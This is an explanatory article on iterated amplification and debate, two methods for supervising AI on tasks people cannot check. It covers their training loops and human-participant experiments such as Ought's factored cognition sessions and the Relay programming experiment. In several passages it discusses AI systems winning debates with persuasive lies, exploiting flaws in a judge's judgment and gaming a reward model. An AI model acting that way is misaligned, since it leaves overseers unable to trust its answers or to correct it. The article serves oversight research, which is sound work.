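# Testing iterated amplification and debate with human participants

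## Background: supervising hard tasks through trees of questions

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to check. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018 papers. In each method, a person handles small questions that bear on the task, without having to assess all of it, and AI systems do the rest. Because the human part consists of asking, answering and comparing, researchers can test the methods with people in every role before training a model.

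Both methods address the difficulty of obtaining a training signal, the information a learning system gets about how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where this signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or say whether a car drove well. Designing a city's transit system has no such source, because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge it, and waiting ten years to see how the system performs is far too slow.

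Developers in this position usually rely on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. Users' reported satisfaction, for example, may track benefit to society fairly well until a system optimises hard for it and manipulating users into high ratings works as well as helping them. A judge's approval is also a proxy. Judges who cannot check answers will reward the one that looks best, so training will produce answers that look good, even without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system learning from human judgments may have no standard of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

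### The task tree

Both methods start from a question nobody can check and work down to questions somebody can. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, explained this to the interviewer Daniel Filan with the question of where to go on holiday. A small task tree for it might look like this:

- Where should I go on holiday?
  - Which climates do I like?
  - What would the flights cost?
    - What is the fare to Bali in January?
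    - What is the fare to Alaska in January?
  - Could I travel in time?
    - Do I need a passport for Bali?
    - How soon could I get one?

The hard question is the root of the tree. Its subquestions sit below it, followed by their own subquestions, down to questions that a person can answer directly, such as by looking up a fare when planning a holiday. The same method applies to problems larger than planning a holiday. Slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* break down the task of managing every detail of a large network's security into possible attacks on its servers and its routers, and eventually into whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

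Someone must also weigh the answers as they are passed back up the tree. A traveller who decides that heat matters more than the fare is expressing a preference that can't be looked up. Christiano and colleagues rely on such judgments. Nothing outside the process defines a good answer, so the way the person splits questions and combines answers defines the goal.

### Amplification and distillation

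Amplification means letting a person answer a question with help from assistants who answer its subquestions. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that ran many of the human experiments, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if, during those minutes, you could hand tasks to 100 assistants, each as able as you and with 15 minutes of their own, whose answers came back to you at once. If every assistant also had 100 assistants, the next level of the tree would hold 10,000 people.

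That growth is the trouble, because nobody can afford to run a deep tree. Distillation gets around the cost: developers train a model to give directly the answers that the slower amplified process gives. The distilled model then serves as the assistant in the next round. With H for the person and X for the model, the whole scheme is one line, repeated:

X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X))

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easiest questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones and leave those to copies of X. X learns from the results, and the process repeats with harder questions. If all goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. The gain in each round can be small, since X can still learn from a team that does ten per cent better than a single copy of X. X can learn by copying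 the answers H gives with help from the copies, or by earning a reward when H, with that help, prefers what X proposes. The choice between these signals affects which human experiment is worth running.

In her summary *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses the network to find better moves, and the network then trains to predict what the search will find. An important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no comparable way to judge its results.

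Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It learned to solve them almost as quickly as ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per puzzle of how to split questions and combine answers, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm filled the role of H, and they write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Experiments with human participants address this question.

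### Debate as one path through the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better (*AI safety via debate*, 2018). In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. On the holiday question, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has nothing to add.

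The full case for Bali is the whole tree, but the two debaters followed only one path down it, to a point the judge could settle, and never discussed beaches or fares. A single path can stand in for the tree because each debater is trying to win when choosing it. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali, she would have raised it. Barnes describes one debater as holding a tree in mind while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the unvisited leaves when the searcher is capable, but almost none when the searcher is poor. The transcript of a single debate between weak players is therefore little evidence of anything. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

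Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program limited to quick calculations (technically, polynomial time). On its own, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a powerful system gives it one proposed solution to check, it can solve the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If two powerful systems debate before it for many rounds and play perfectly, it can solve the problems in PSPACE, which contains everything solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. Bob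 points to that half, Alice must split it in turn, and the range shrinks until one number is left for the judge to test. Amplification also reaches PSPACE, because the class includes recursion down a tree of moderate depth. Irving and colleagues rightly call these arguments "analogies only", since the proof assumes perfect players and a judge who never errs.

The two methods differ in who looks for the weak spot. In basic amplification, the person has to think of the useful subquestions, and an independent copy of the model answers each one. In debate, an opponent searches for the weak spot, which helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to sift through. However, the answers come from debaters with a stake in the outcome.

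### The assumption under test

Amplification can work only if people can split hard thinking into pieces and do each piece with little context. Ought calls the question of whether this is possible "factored cognition". The question is about thinking in general, and even if the answer is yes, making an AI system safe would still require a training method.

Andreas Stuhlmüller described the strict form of the test in a talk for Ought (2018). Each participant gets a workspace with one question, a notepad and perhaps 15 minutes. The participant can reply, take notes or ask subquestions, which go to other people. Questions and answers may contain pointers to longer texts, so a participant can ask about a book without pasting it in. Only questions, answers and these pointers pass between workspaces. Participants are isolated in this way because somebody who worked on a problem for a week would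 build up an understanding that the record would not capture, so a model could not learn it.

There are decent reasons to expect some success. Organisations regularly outperform the individuals in them, and Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model would have no office politics and could work in sequence on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Stuhlmüller also noted that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, so if the approach fails on a problem, it is because people working in short stints cannot find the right algorithm for it.

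They may well not find it. Stuhlmüller's own list of hard cases includes puzzles whose solutions come in the shower the next morning and fact-checkers' judgments that rest on impressions hard to put into words. The hardest case is probably an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who reaches it has solved dozens of simpler exercises and formed concepts along the way. Newcomers with 15 minutes each would have to convey all of that to one another in writing, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear how.

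Debate is less demanding because the judge sees a whole path through the tree, though only one. Irving and colleagues still worry about a debate of 100 statements when the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold. Debate would lead judges to better verdicts than they would reach alone if they drop a bias once somebody exposes it, but to worse ones if they welcome arguments that favor the bias. They offer this as intuition and do not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

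### People in place of models

Irving and Askell proposed to find out by experiment, with people standing in for the AI systems. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, but they don't hide the substitution. Two people debate before a third, so the experiment is social science and needs no machine learning. In 2019 this was almost the only option, because no AI system could sustain a debate in ordinary language, and the problems Irving and Askell cared about might not appear in the toy tasks that systems could handle.

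A human expert is no cleverer than the judge, so the experimenter has to give the expert some other advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest using experts who know more than the judge. In an example from Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, experts read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of wood pulp and ice. A judge who has never seen the article must decide whether the plan could have worked. In Barnes's experiments, people with a background in physics debated physics problems before judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Debate was also easier to stage than amplification, because it needs only three people, while a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who must not know the wider context.

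Such experiments can provide evidence on whether people can split a task usefully and recombine the pieces, and whether a judge can tell the right answer from a well-defended wrong one. They cannot show that training would produce the intended behaviour. For amplification, one of the conditions Cotra considers necessary is that distillation preserve the human overseer's intentions, and experiments with people provide no evidence on that. For debate, Irving and colleagues distinguish whether the best play is honest from whether training finds the best play. They describe a cycle that could prevent training from finding it, in which both debaters learn honesty, then lose the habit of exposing lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying again and wins.

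Experiments with human participants also have a gap. They need to show how judges fare against the best possible debaters, but volunteers may be bad at lying, so an honest win could reflect the liar's lack of practice. Irving and Askell worry most about this kind of error, where a method that does not work appears to succeed. Failures in debate experiments should therefore count for more than successes, because if an amateur can fool the judge under a given set of rules, a capable model presumably can too.

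A failed attempt at decomposition is weaker evidence against the method, because a small team can only try a small tree, and Ought's question covers trees of any size. Even if a debate protocol worked among people, Barnes did not expect strong assurance that it would be good enough for training powerful AI systems. Irving and Askell think a finding that one debate format is reliably better than another may be more likely to hold for future systems than a finding, even one held with 90 per cent confidence, that a given format favours the truth.

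The original reason for using people no longer applies. Language models now argue fluently and can fill the expert's role, often with knowledge that the judge lacks, and by 2022 Ought was publishing tools for composing language-model calls into larger programs. But the verdicts that train the system still come from people, or from a model that has learned to predict people's verdicts. If a format leads people to reward wrong answers, stronger debaters will exploit it more thoroughly. As Irving and Askell put it, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." An experiment with a model as expert and a person as judge still tests human judgment, with an expert closer in strength to the systems that amplification and debate are supposed to supervise.

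## The supervised and reinforcement-learning variants, and the experiment each calls for

In the supervised variant of iterated amplification, the model copies the amplified person's answers. In the reinforcement-learning variant, it earns a reward when that person prefers its answer. An experimenter testing amplification with people therefore has to choose whether to measure how well they answer questions or how well they compare answers.

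### Copying the amplified person's answers

Christiano and colleagues used the supervised variant for their algorithmic puzzles. With H for the person and X for the model, as before, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The system draws a question Q from a pool of training questions.
2. H asks a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H repeats this a fixed number of times, and each subquestion can depend on the answers so far.
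3. H combines the subanswers into an answer, A.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A).

Write p(A | Q) for the probability that X, when asked Q, would answer A. Training adjusts X to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the pool:

log p(A | Q), where A is the answer from Amplify(H, X)

The formula includes only the question and the final answer, so X doesn't train on the subquestions and may reach A in a very different way from H. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

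No person could work through enough passes to train a model, so a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. H′ then takes H's place in most passes. H′ has to keep learning because X's subanswers change as X improves. The designer also has to include subquestions in the question pool, along with the questions people want answered. If H splits a holiday question into questions about fares and X has never trained on fares, the subanswers will be useless.

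### Rewarding the answers the amplified person prefers

Christiano set out the default form of the other loop in a 2018 online discussion of the debate paper by Irving and colleagues:

1. X samples two answers to Q, A₁ and A₂.
2. H asks subquestions that help to compare them, and copies of X answer.
3. H picks the better answer, and training makes X more likely to produce answers that H would pick.

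Let C(A₁, A₂) be 1 if H prefers A₁ and −1 if H prefers A₂. A standard way to carry out the third step is to change X's parameters in proportion to

C(A₁, A₂) × ∇ log p(A₁ | Q)

Moving X's parameters in the direction ∇ log p(A₁ | Q) makes A₁ more likely. The reinforcement-learning update moves them in that direction when A₁ wins and in the opposite direction when it loses. The supervised update has the same form, with A in place of A₁ and no factor in front, so it treats whatever the amplified person wrote as a win.

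The update has to treat A₂ as a fixed opponent, because both answers come from the same model, so wins and losses cancel and the average of C can never rise above zero. Christiano describes the method in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on the website Arbital, and gives a reason for preferring comparisons to scores. A score for a single answer depends on what else the system could have produced, which the rater may not know. Scores must also be sensitive enough to reward a small improvement and consistent enough that noise doesn't hide it. But people's comparisons can be circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so that no answer is best. If training settles at all, it settles on a mix of answers that no alternative reliably beats, which Christiano thinks is good enough for most purposes.

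It is less obvious why this loop should keep improving. William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, illustrated the problem with an Atari game. H needs help judging moves, but a model that learns to output good moves does not obviously get better at judging them. Saunders's solution is that judging a move breaks down into further questions, such as "What is the most useful information about the consequences of this move?" X also answers these questions and earns rewards for answering them well. Better subanswers lead to better comparisons, which give X a more accurate reward.

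### From training signal to experiment

In 2019, Ought illustrated the two kinds of experiment with the task of listing the nouns in a sentence, such as "The dog chased a ball across the park." In factored generation, a participant has to return the list. She might ask one assistant for the nouns in "The dog chased" and another for the nouns in "a ball across the park", then combine their answers into "dog, ball, park". H has the same job in the supervised loop, but gets help from copies of X instead of other people.

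In factored evaluation, the participant receives two finished lists, say "dog, ball, park" and "dog, chased, park", and chooses the better one. She only needs to ask about the words that differ, in this case whether "ball" and "chased" are nouns. Choosing between answers in this way is H's job in the reinforcement-learning loop. This saves little work for eight words, but for a long book, a generation tree would have to cover every page, while an evaluation tree could cover only the disputed entries.

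However, if both lists being compared leave out "ball", neither is penalised, so the reward will not favour including the word until X happens to propose a list that has it. In factored generation, a participant who works through the sentence piece by piece should find "ball" without anyone proposing it.

| | Supervised variant | Reinforcement-learning variant |
|---|---|---|
| Matching experiment | Factored generation | Factored evaluation |
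| Participant's job at each node | Write an answer from the subanswers | Choose between two answers |
| Who supplies the answers | Participants further down the tree | Experts standing in for the model |
| Main danger to test for | Honest mistakes and lost context | Wrong answers designed to win |

The last row follows from the training signal. Training a model to copy does not reward it for misleading anyone, so a factored generation experiment can reasonably use participants who all want the right answer. Rewarding a model when its answer is preferred also rewards persuasive errors. Two sincere experts would not reproduce that incentive, so Ought's factored evaluation pairs an honest expert with a malicious one.

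Ought ran factored generation experiments first and switched to factored evaluation in March 2019. One reason was that if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their ability from small steps. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation had also needed an extremely large tree for any task of interest.

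To reduce the size of the trees, Ought considered having experts answer for whole subtrees, so that participants would expand only the most difficult ones. Someone then has to choose which subtrees to expand, and a good candidate is an adversary who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails. With experts supplying answers and an adversary looking for faults in them, the experiment is already close to factored evaluation.

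### Breaking a cipher without a codebreaker

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, raised a more basic objection to the supervised variant in the 2018 discussion. Suppose the task is to design a strong cryptosystem, and one subtask is to try to break a candidate design. If the model learns by copying, Dai argued, the overseer must know how to build a tree of questions that leads to a break. That seems to require an expert in codebreaking, and even an expert would be limited to known lines of attack unless amplification offered a way to invent new ones. With debate or the reinforcement-learning variant, the overseer only has to recognise a successful attack when the model produces one.

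Christiano replied that the overseer needs no such expertise, because a supervised tree can copy trial and error. To solve a task, the person does the following:

- Ask an assistant to solve the task.
- Ask another assistant to solve the same task.
- Generate a random candidate solution.
- Compare the three and return the best.

A simple calculation shows how X could improve. Suppose that X starts by guessing at random and copies the person perfectly in every round. In the first round, the person picks the best of three random guesses. In the second, each of the two assistants gives an answer as good as the best of three, so with one new random guess, the person is in effect picking the best of seven. The number roughly doubles each round, and after ten rounds X answers as well as the best of 2,047 guesses. The only knowledge of codes the person contributes is the ability to tell a better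 attack from a worse one.

Christiano did not recommend this breakdown, which he called "dangerous in the same way that RL is dangerous". It searches for whatever the person rates most highly, so if an answer looks excellent because it exploits a weakness in the person's judgment, the person will select it and X will learn to copy it. Christiano would prefer a breakdown that avoids such a search, and did not see why finding one should take a codebreaker. Some problems have no structure to exploit and can only be solved by trying things. For these, he thought amplification would have to make the search itself safe, by controlling how it generates or evaluates candidates.

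Christiano's reply answers Dai's claim about what the supervised variant can do, though it does less to show that the variant is safe. Copying people is attractive because the model should do only what people would do, but that is little reassurance if the people are running a blind search. An overseer who wants to avoid a blind search still has to find a better way to split the problem. Irving was also cautious on this point, writing in the same discussion that amplification seems less adversarial than debate because it is purely supervised, but that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on the difference.

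Dai's objection is stronger for experiments with people than for training. In theory, the doubling adds little work because X learns from each round before the next begins. People can't be distilled, so an experimenter would have to build the whole tree, and comparing those 2,047 guesses would take 1,023 participants. Factored generation with a realistic number of people therefore depends on somebody knowing how to split the task. In factored evaluation, an expert can supply the attack and the judge can test it, for example by checking whether it decrypts a message.

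Saunders took Christiano's point further in the 2019 post, arguing that the two variants differ less than they seem to. In Saunders's example, an amplified person can score any answer to a question. In the supervised version, this person scores many sampled answers and keeps the best, and the model learns to output it. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model samples one answer at a time, and the score determines how much more likely that answer becomes. With perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, both versions would learn to give the highest-scoring answer.

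Dai objected that this is not really imitation. If the amplified person searches only a little, perhaps out of caution, a faithful copy should do the same, and it would not end up at the highest-scoring answer. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed, and described Saunders's supervised version as reinforcement learning by random search. Saunders replied that nothing in the supervised variant stops the person from running a full search. The designer could forbid it, but it might be hard to do that and keep the system capable, and nobody had worked out what a "safe limited search" would look like. I think the disagreement is more about the instructions given to the person than about the algorithm, since the supervised variant is only as cautious as the people it copies.

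Dai also asked what happens when the amplified person's judgment has a flaw. If training runs long enough, the model will eventually sample an answer that scores well because of the flaw, and the reward will make that answer more likely until the model gives it routinely. Saunders agreed and thought both variants had this problem. Saunders described two hoped-for solutions as IOUs, still to be worked out: the overseer could spend more effort on each new sample as the number of samples grows, or could reject many good answers to keep out bad ones.

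### Why imperfect copying needs a measure of better and worse

The arithmetic in the cipher example assumed perfect copies, which no real model makes. In *Against mimicry*, another essay on Arbital, Christiano shows how an imperfect copy can go badly wrong. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack blocks, but it needs ten seconds, though it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

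If the goal is to match the person as often as possible, the robot should knock the blocks over every time, because the person does this in 5 per cent of trials and never stacks slowly. Knocking the blocks over also scores better on several standard measures of similarity. Everyone wants the robot to stack slowly and successfully, but the demonstrations don't include that behaviour or show that it is better than failure.

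Text has the same difficulty. Suppose the amplified person answers "dog, ball, park" and X can produce only "dog, ball" or "log, ball, park". The second list is closer letter by letter, with only one letter wrong. But it includes a word that isn't in the sentence and omits one that is, so anyone asked to choose would take the first. Copying requires a measure of distance between answers, as Ought noted when explaining its switch. A comparison supplies one and a demonstration doesn't, because a comparison ranks the answers that the model can give.

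Amplification makes the gap between model and target hard to avoid, because each round is supposed to produce an amplified person who is more capable than X, the model that copies them. Christiano added in the 2018 discussion that copying an expert exactly is generally much harder than doing the expert's task. A model that writes its answer piece by piece has to predict how the expert would continue from each point, which may be harder than producing a good answer of its own.

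In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano also proposes repairing imitation by having the person try to be easy to copy. The person performs the task while trying to pass for the machine, the machine tries to pass for the person, and a second AI system guesses which is which. In the block example, the person would slow down to ten seconds so that the robot could match a successful attempt. The method works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. It would fail if the person could only walk and the machine could only crawl, even though both can move.

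*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a direct test of the two signals on a task tree. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages, the model summarised the passages, and then it summarised the summaries until one remained. Human labellers wrote summaries for the model to copy. They also chose between pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The labellers didn't have to read the book for either task. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading it would have made each piece of data more than 50 times as expensive.

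The model that also trained on comparisons clearly outperformed the one that only copied, and reward training also scaled better on shorter sections. The copying model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* includes a woman named Laura with breast cancer and leaves out his election. The rewarded model's best summary covers the election, the Affordable Care Act and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Even so, only about 5 per cent of the rewarded model's summaries matched the quality of human ones, and many left out important details. To discourage the model from gaming the reward, Wu and colleagues penalised it for drifting far from its starting point, which was typically the best copying model. Because an algorithm did all the splitting, the project provides no evidence on whether people can split tasks well.

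More recent practice suggests that copying isn't always a poor training signal. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that for smaller language models, copying a large model's written reasoning is cheaper than reinforcement learning and works notably better. But the large model had itself gained that ability through reinforcement learning. Developers also alternate the two methods. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training a model with rewards until progress levelled off, training the earlier model to copy its answers, and then resuming training with rewards. Christiano had expected amplification to use a similar combination of imitation and reinforcement learning.

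### Choosing which subquestions to check

Both loops train on one question at a time, so someone has to choose the questions. Wu and colleagues began with the opening passages of each book, because later summaries depend on earlier ones. Once the model could handle a whole tree, they picked a random level and then a random task on that level. Any given passage of a long book rarely comes up this way, so an error in it rarely comes up either.

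Suppose that a tree contains 10,000 nodes, that X answers exactly one of them wrongly, and that this error is enough to make the root answer wrong. A trainer checks 1,000 nodes at random, and each check is perfectly reliable. A single check misses the faulty node with probability 0.9999. If the trainer may draw the same node twice, the chance of finding the fault is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

If all 1,000 checks fall on different nodes, the chance of finding the faulty one is exactly 10 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the trainer would need about 30,000 checks with repeats, or 9,500 without, which is nearly the whole tree. Random checking is much better at finding common errors. If ten nodes were faulty instead of one, the same 1,000 checks with repeats would find at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. The method is weak against rare but serious errors, and rewarding a system for winning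 encourages such errors.

A debater who knows where the error lies can steer the discussion towards it, if training treats the whole debate as one game and rewards the debater for winning. Debate can therefore be used to choose which subquestions to train on, which Christiano regarded as its main advantage and as his main argument for it in 2015. If each question in the tree splits into ten, four choices are enough to reach any of 10,000 questions at the bottom from the root.

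The reinforcement-learning variant is very similar to debate, since in both a person compares two answers with help on subquestions. But in amplification, X is rewarded for each subanswer alone, as if the subquestion were the root question. A debater has a stake in the original question, and so has a reason to look for the decisive weakness in an answer but also to hide one.

In amplification, the model that asks subquestions would normally learn by copying people. To give amplification the same ability to search, Irving and colleagues suggest training this model against the one that answers, to help expose inconsistencies in the answers. Without such an opponent, amplification needs a tree ten levels deep to find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs. In a debate, Alice names one place, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two.

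Similar arithmetic applies to experiments where a human expert picks the one path to run. With ten branches at each of four steps, an expert who picks the right branch 80 per cent of the time reaches the faulty answer in 41 per cent of debates, compared with one in 10,000 for an expert who picks at random.

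## People splitting up a task without seeing the whole

In factored generation, the participants split the task and assemble the answer themselves, without an expert who knows where the weak spot is. None of them knows the whole tree, and even the person at the root sees only the answers to a few subquestions, without the work behind them.

Experimenters deliberately limit what participants know, because knowledge from outside the tree can hide a failure of decomposition. Suppose the root question is why the hero of a novel crashed his car, and the participant at the root asks only whether he was drunk. An assistant who knows nothing about the novel looks up the scene and replies that he was sober. An assistant who has read the book guesses why the question was asked and replies that he was sober but that his brother had cut the brakes. The root answer is then right and the experimenter records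 a success, although the split missed the cause of the crash.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, explains how strict the rule is. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem should be able to solve each subtask without even knowing that it involves physics. Most teamwork differs because colleagues usually know what they are working on.

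### Reading tests in 90-second turns

In the first half of 2018, Ought built two tools for such experiments. Mosaic was a web application in which people could build trees of questions and answers. Patchwork was a command-line program meant as the basis for a later version with many users and more automation. Ought first tried Mosaic only informally, with one person breaking down a whole question and so seeing every part of it. It planned to compare this with a group of about five isolated people, to learn how much harder isolation made the work. A human manager was going to hand out the questions, but that job was harder than expected, so Ought wrote a scheduler to do it.

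The scheduler showed each participant one workspace at a time and held back a question until its subquestions had answers. Every workspace had a time budget, and a participant who asked a subquestion could give it some of that budget. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

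Ought found that a question which took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours when they split it up. That is roughly twelve times as long, and the increase in total working time is larger if several people were working during those hours. The sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty.

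It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from decomposition. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters in each workspace. Participants also had no settled norms on basic matters, such as whether to use a whole time budget or return what was left. Other features of the sessions may have made splitting up a task look easier than it is. At most ten people were available, so the same person probably worked on several questions from one tree, and participants discussed strategy in a group chat.

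### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 amplification paper, had the idea for a looser experiment called Relay. Goldhaber ran it with Ought's input from September to November 2018. Players worked on a problem one after another, for ten minutes each, and could organise the work however they liked. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved with short computer programs. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem. Later players also saw a shared document of notes and the code written so far. A chain of players ended when one of them computed the correct answer.

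In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

The success rate of one in ten is less damning than it sounds, because 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players, working alone, would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The typical chain therefore stopped at about the point where a single person might have finished, with no extra time for handing over the work. Some of the volunteers could not have solved the problems alone either, so chains may have failed more because of the players' ability than because the work was split. There was also no proper comparison with people working by themselves.

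The individual chains are more informative than the success rate. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and found the answer in three turns. On another, 13 attempts got to within 0.00000001 of the correct value. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about the digits of numbers. They made progress, but one line of the code handled the first digit incorrectly, and no player had fixed it by the end. Each player's ten minutes was too short to understand a program that size and find the error.

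One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when given a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That job took ten minutes and required no understanding of the larger problem. Amplification depends on subquestions that can be answered without that understanding. Debugging was different because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

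Players got better at leaving such jobs for each other. They labelled their notes so that newcomers knew what to skip, wrote tests for parts of the code, and sometimes gave up a turn to tidy the document. But players usually needed several attempts to learn how to help the next person instead of trying to reach the answer themselves.

Relay limited people's time but not their context, because everybody knew the root problem and could read all the earlier work. Having this context makes the work easier than in factored generation, but absorbing it can make the work harder. A newcomer might have to learn the whole history of a problem, while a participant in a tree gets one small question. Relay's failures therefore don't directly show that factored generation would fail. Goldhaber later wrote that little could be concluded about the larger scientific question, because the problems, the teams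 or the software might have caused the failures.

### Trees too large to run

The reading sessions give an idea of how quickly the work grows. If splitting a task always took twelve times as much work as doing it alone, a task that fills one person's eight-hour day would take 96 hours, or 3,840 turns of 90 seconds. Under strict isolation, every question in the tree would also need a new person. The overhead is probably even higher for long tasks, because there is more context to pass along.

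Software can save some of this labour by reusing an earlier response when the same situation comes up again. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with Affable, the successor to Patchwork. He used questions and answers to evaluate two tiny programs in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the recorded steps were enough for Affable to run any other program in that language without human help. This works because the steps of a computation repeat exactly, which questions about a passage of prose rarely do.

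Ought gave up factored generation in March 2019 partly because of the size of the trees. Experts can answer whole subtrees as a shortcut, but this brings back the outside knowledge that the design is meant to exclude, and it could hide the places where decomposition would fail. Having an adversary choose which subtrees to expand can guard against that, but the result is close to factored evaluation.

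Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, defended keeping the experiments small. Their purpose was to get feedback on a set-up that changed from week to week, and Stuhlmüller thought scaling up any version so far would have been a mistake. That seems right, but it also means Ought dropped the design without gathering much evidence for or against it.

### Wentworth's objection and Shah's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the answer was obvious before anyone ran an experiment. *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), which Wentworth presents as intuitions rather than a considered view, compares the tree of assistants to an infinite bureaucracy. Wentworth responds to the objection that copies of a model would have no office politics by arguing that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still work badly because coordination and clean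 ways to divide up the work are scarce.

Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from ordinary business. When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract, the owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better one. People have had centuries to solve this kind of problem and could have made plenty of money by solving it, but they have found no general solution.

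Wentworth also points to Relay. A participant had called it a failure, saying that people repeated each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth considers this a fair match for the published account, but that account is more mixed. Notes piled up and confused people, yet the players on Prize Strings succeeded by building on earlier turns.

In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth added that in a very large tree, a participant near the bottom may ignore the question and reply that the person at the root urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping enough, the next person up passes it on, whether or not it is true. A big enough tree will produce many such messages, and the ones people find hardest not to repeat will reach the root. This can happen even if everyone means well. The trees Ought could run would probably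 be too small to reveal this problem.

Rohin Shah, who took part in the same discussion, had expected Relay to struggle. Before anyone played, Shah considered a Project Euler problem that might take one person five hours and predicted a slowdown of more than fiftyfold. At that rate, the problem would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, about five times the work that went into all 40 problems. Shah was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, though partly because the fifth player might solve one alone and ignore what the first four had written. Someone who expected these results and still favours amplification has no reason to change their mind because of them.

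Shah also gave two reasons why a tree of models might do better than an office. The first was that the same model fills every position, so developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depends on this, proposals should make it central and somebody should test it on people now. Shah's second reason was that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model approximates a team of 2^100 members, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. This did not persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

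Elsewhere, Shah said that Ought looked for tasks where success would help build a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that decomposition can't work. The exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook is a good example. If a group of newcomers solved it, a tree could apparently replace even slow learning, but very little would follow if they failed. Shah never expected a small group to solve it without extra tricks, such as automating part of the work.

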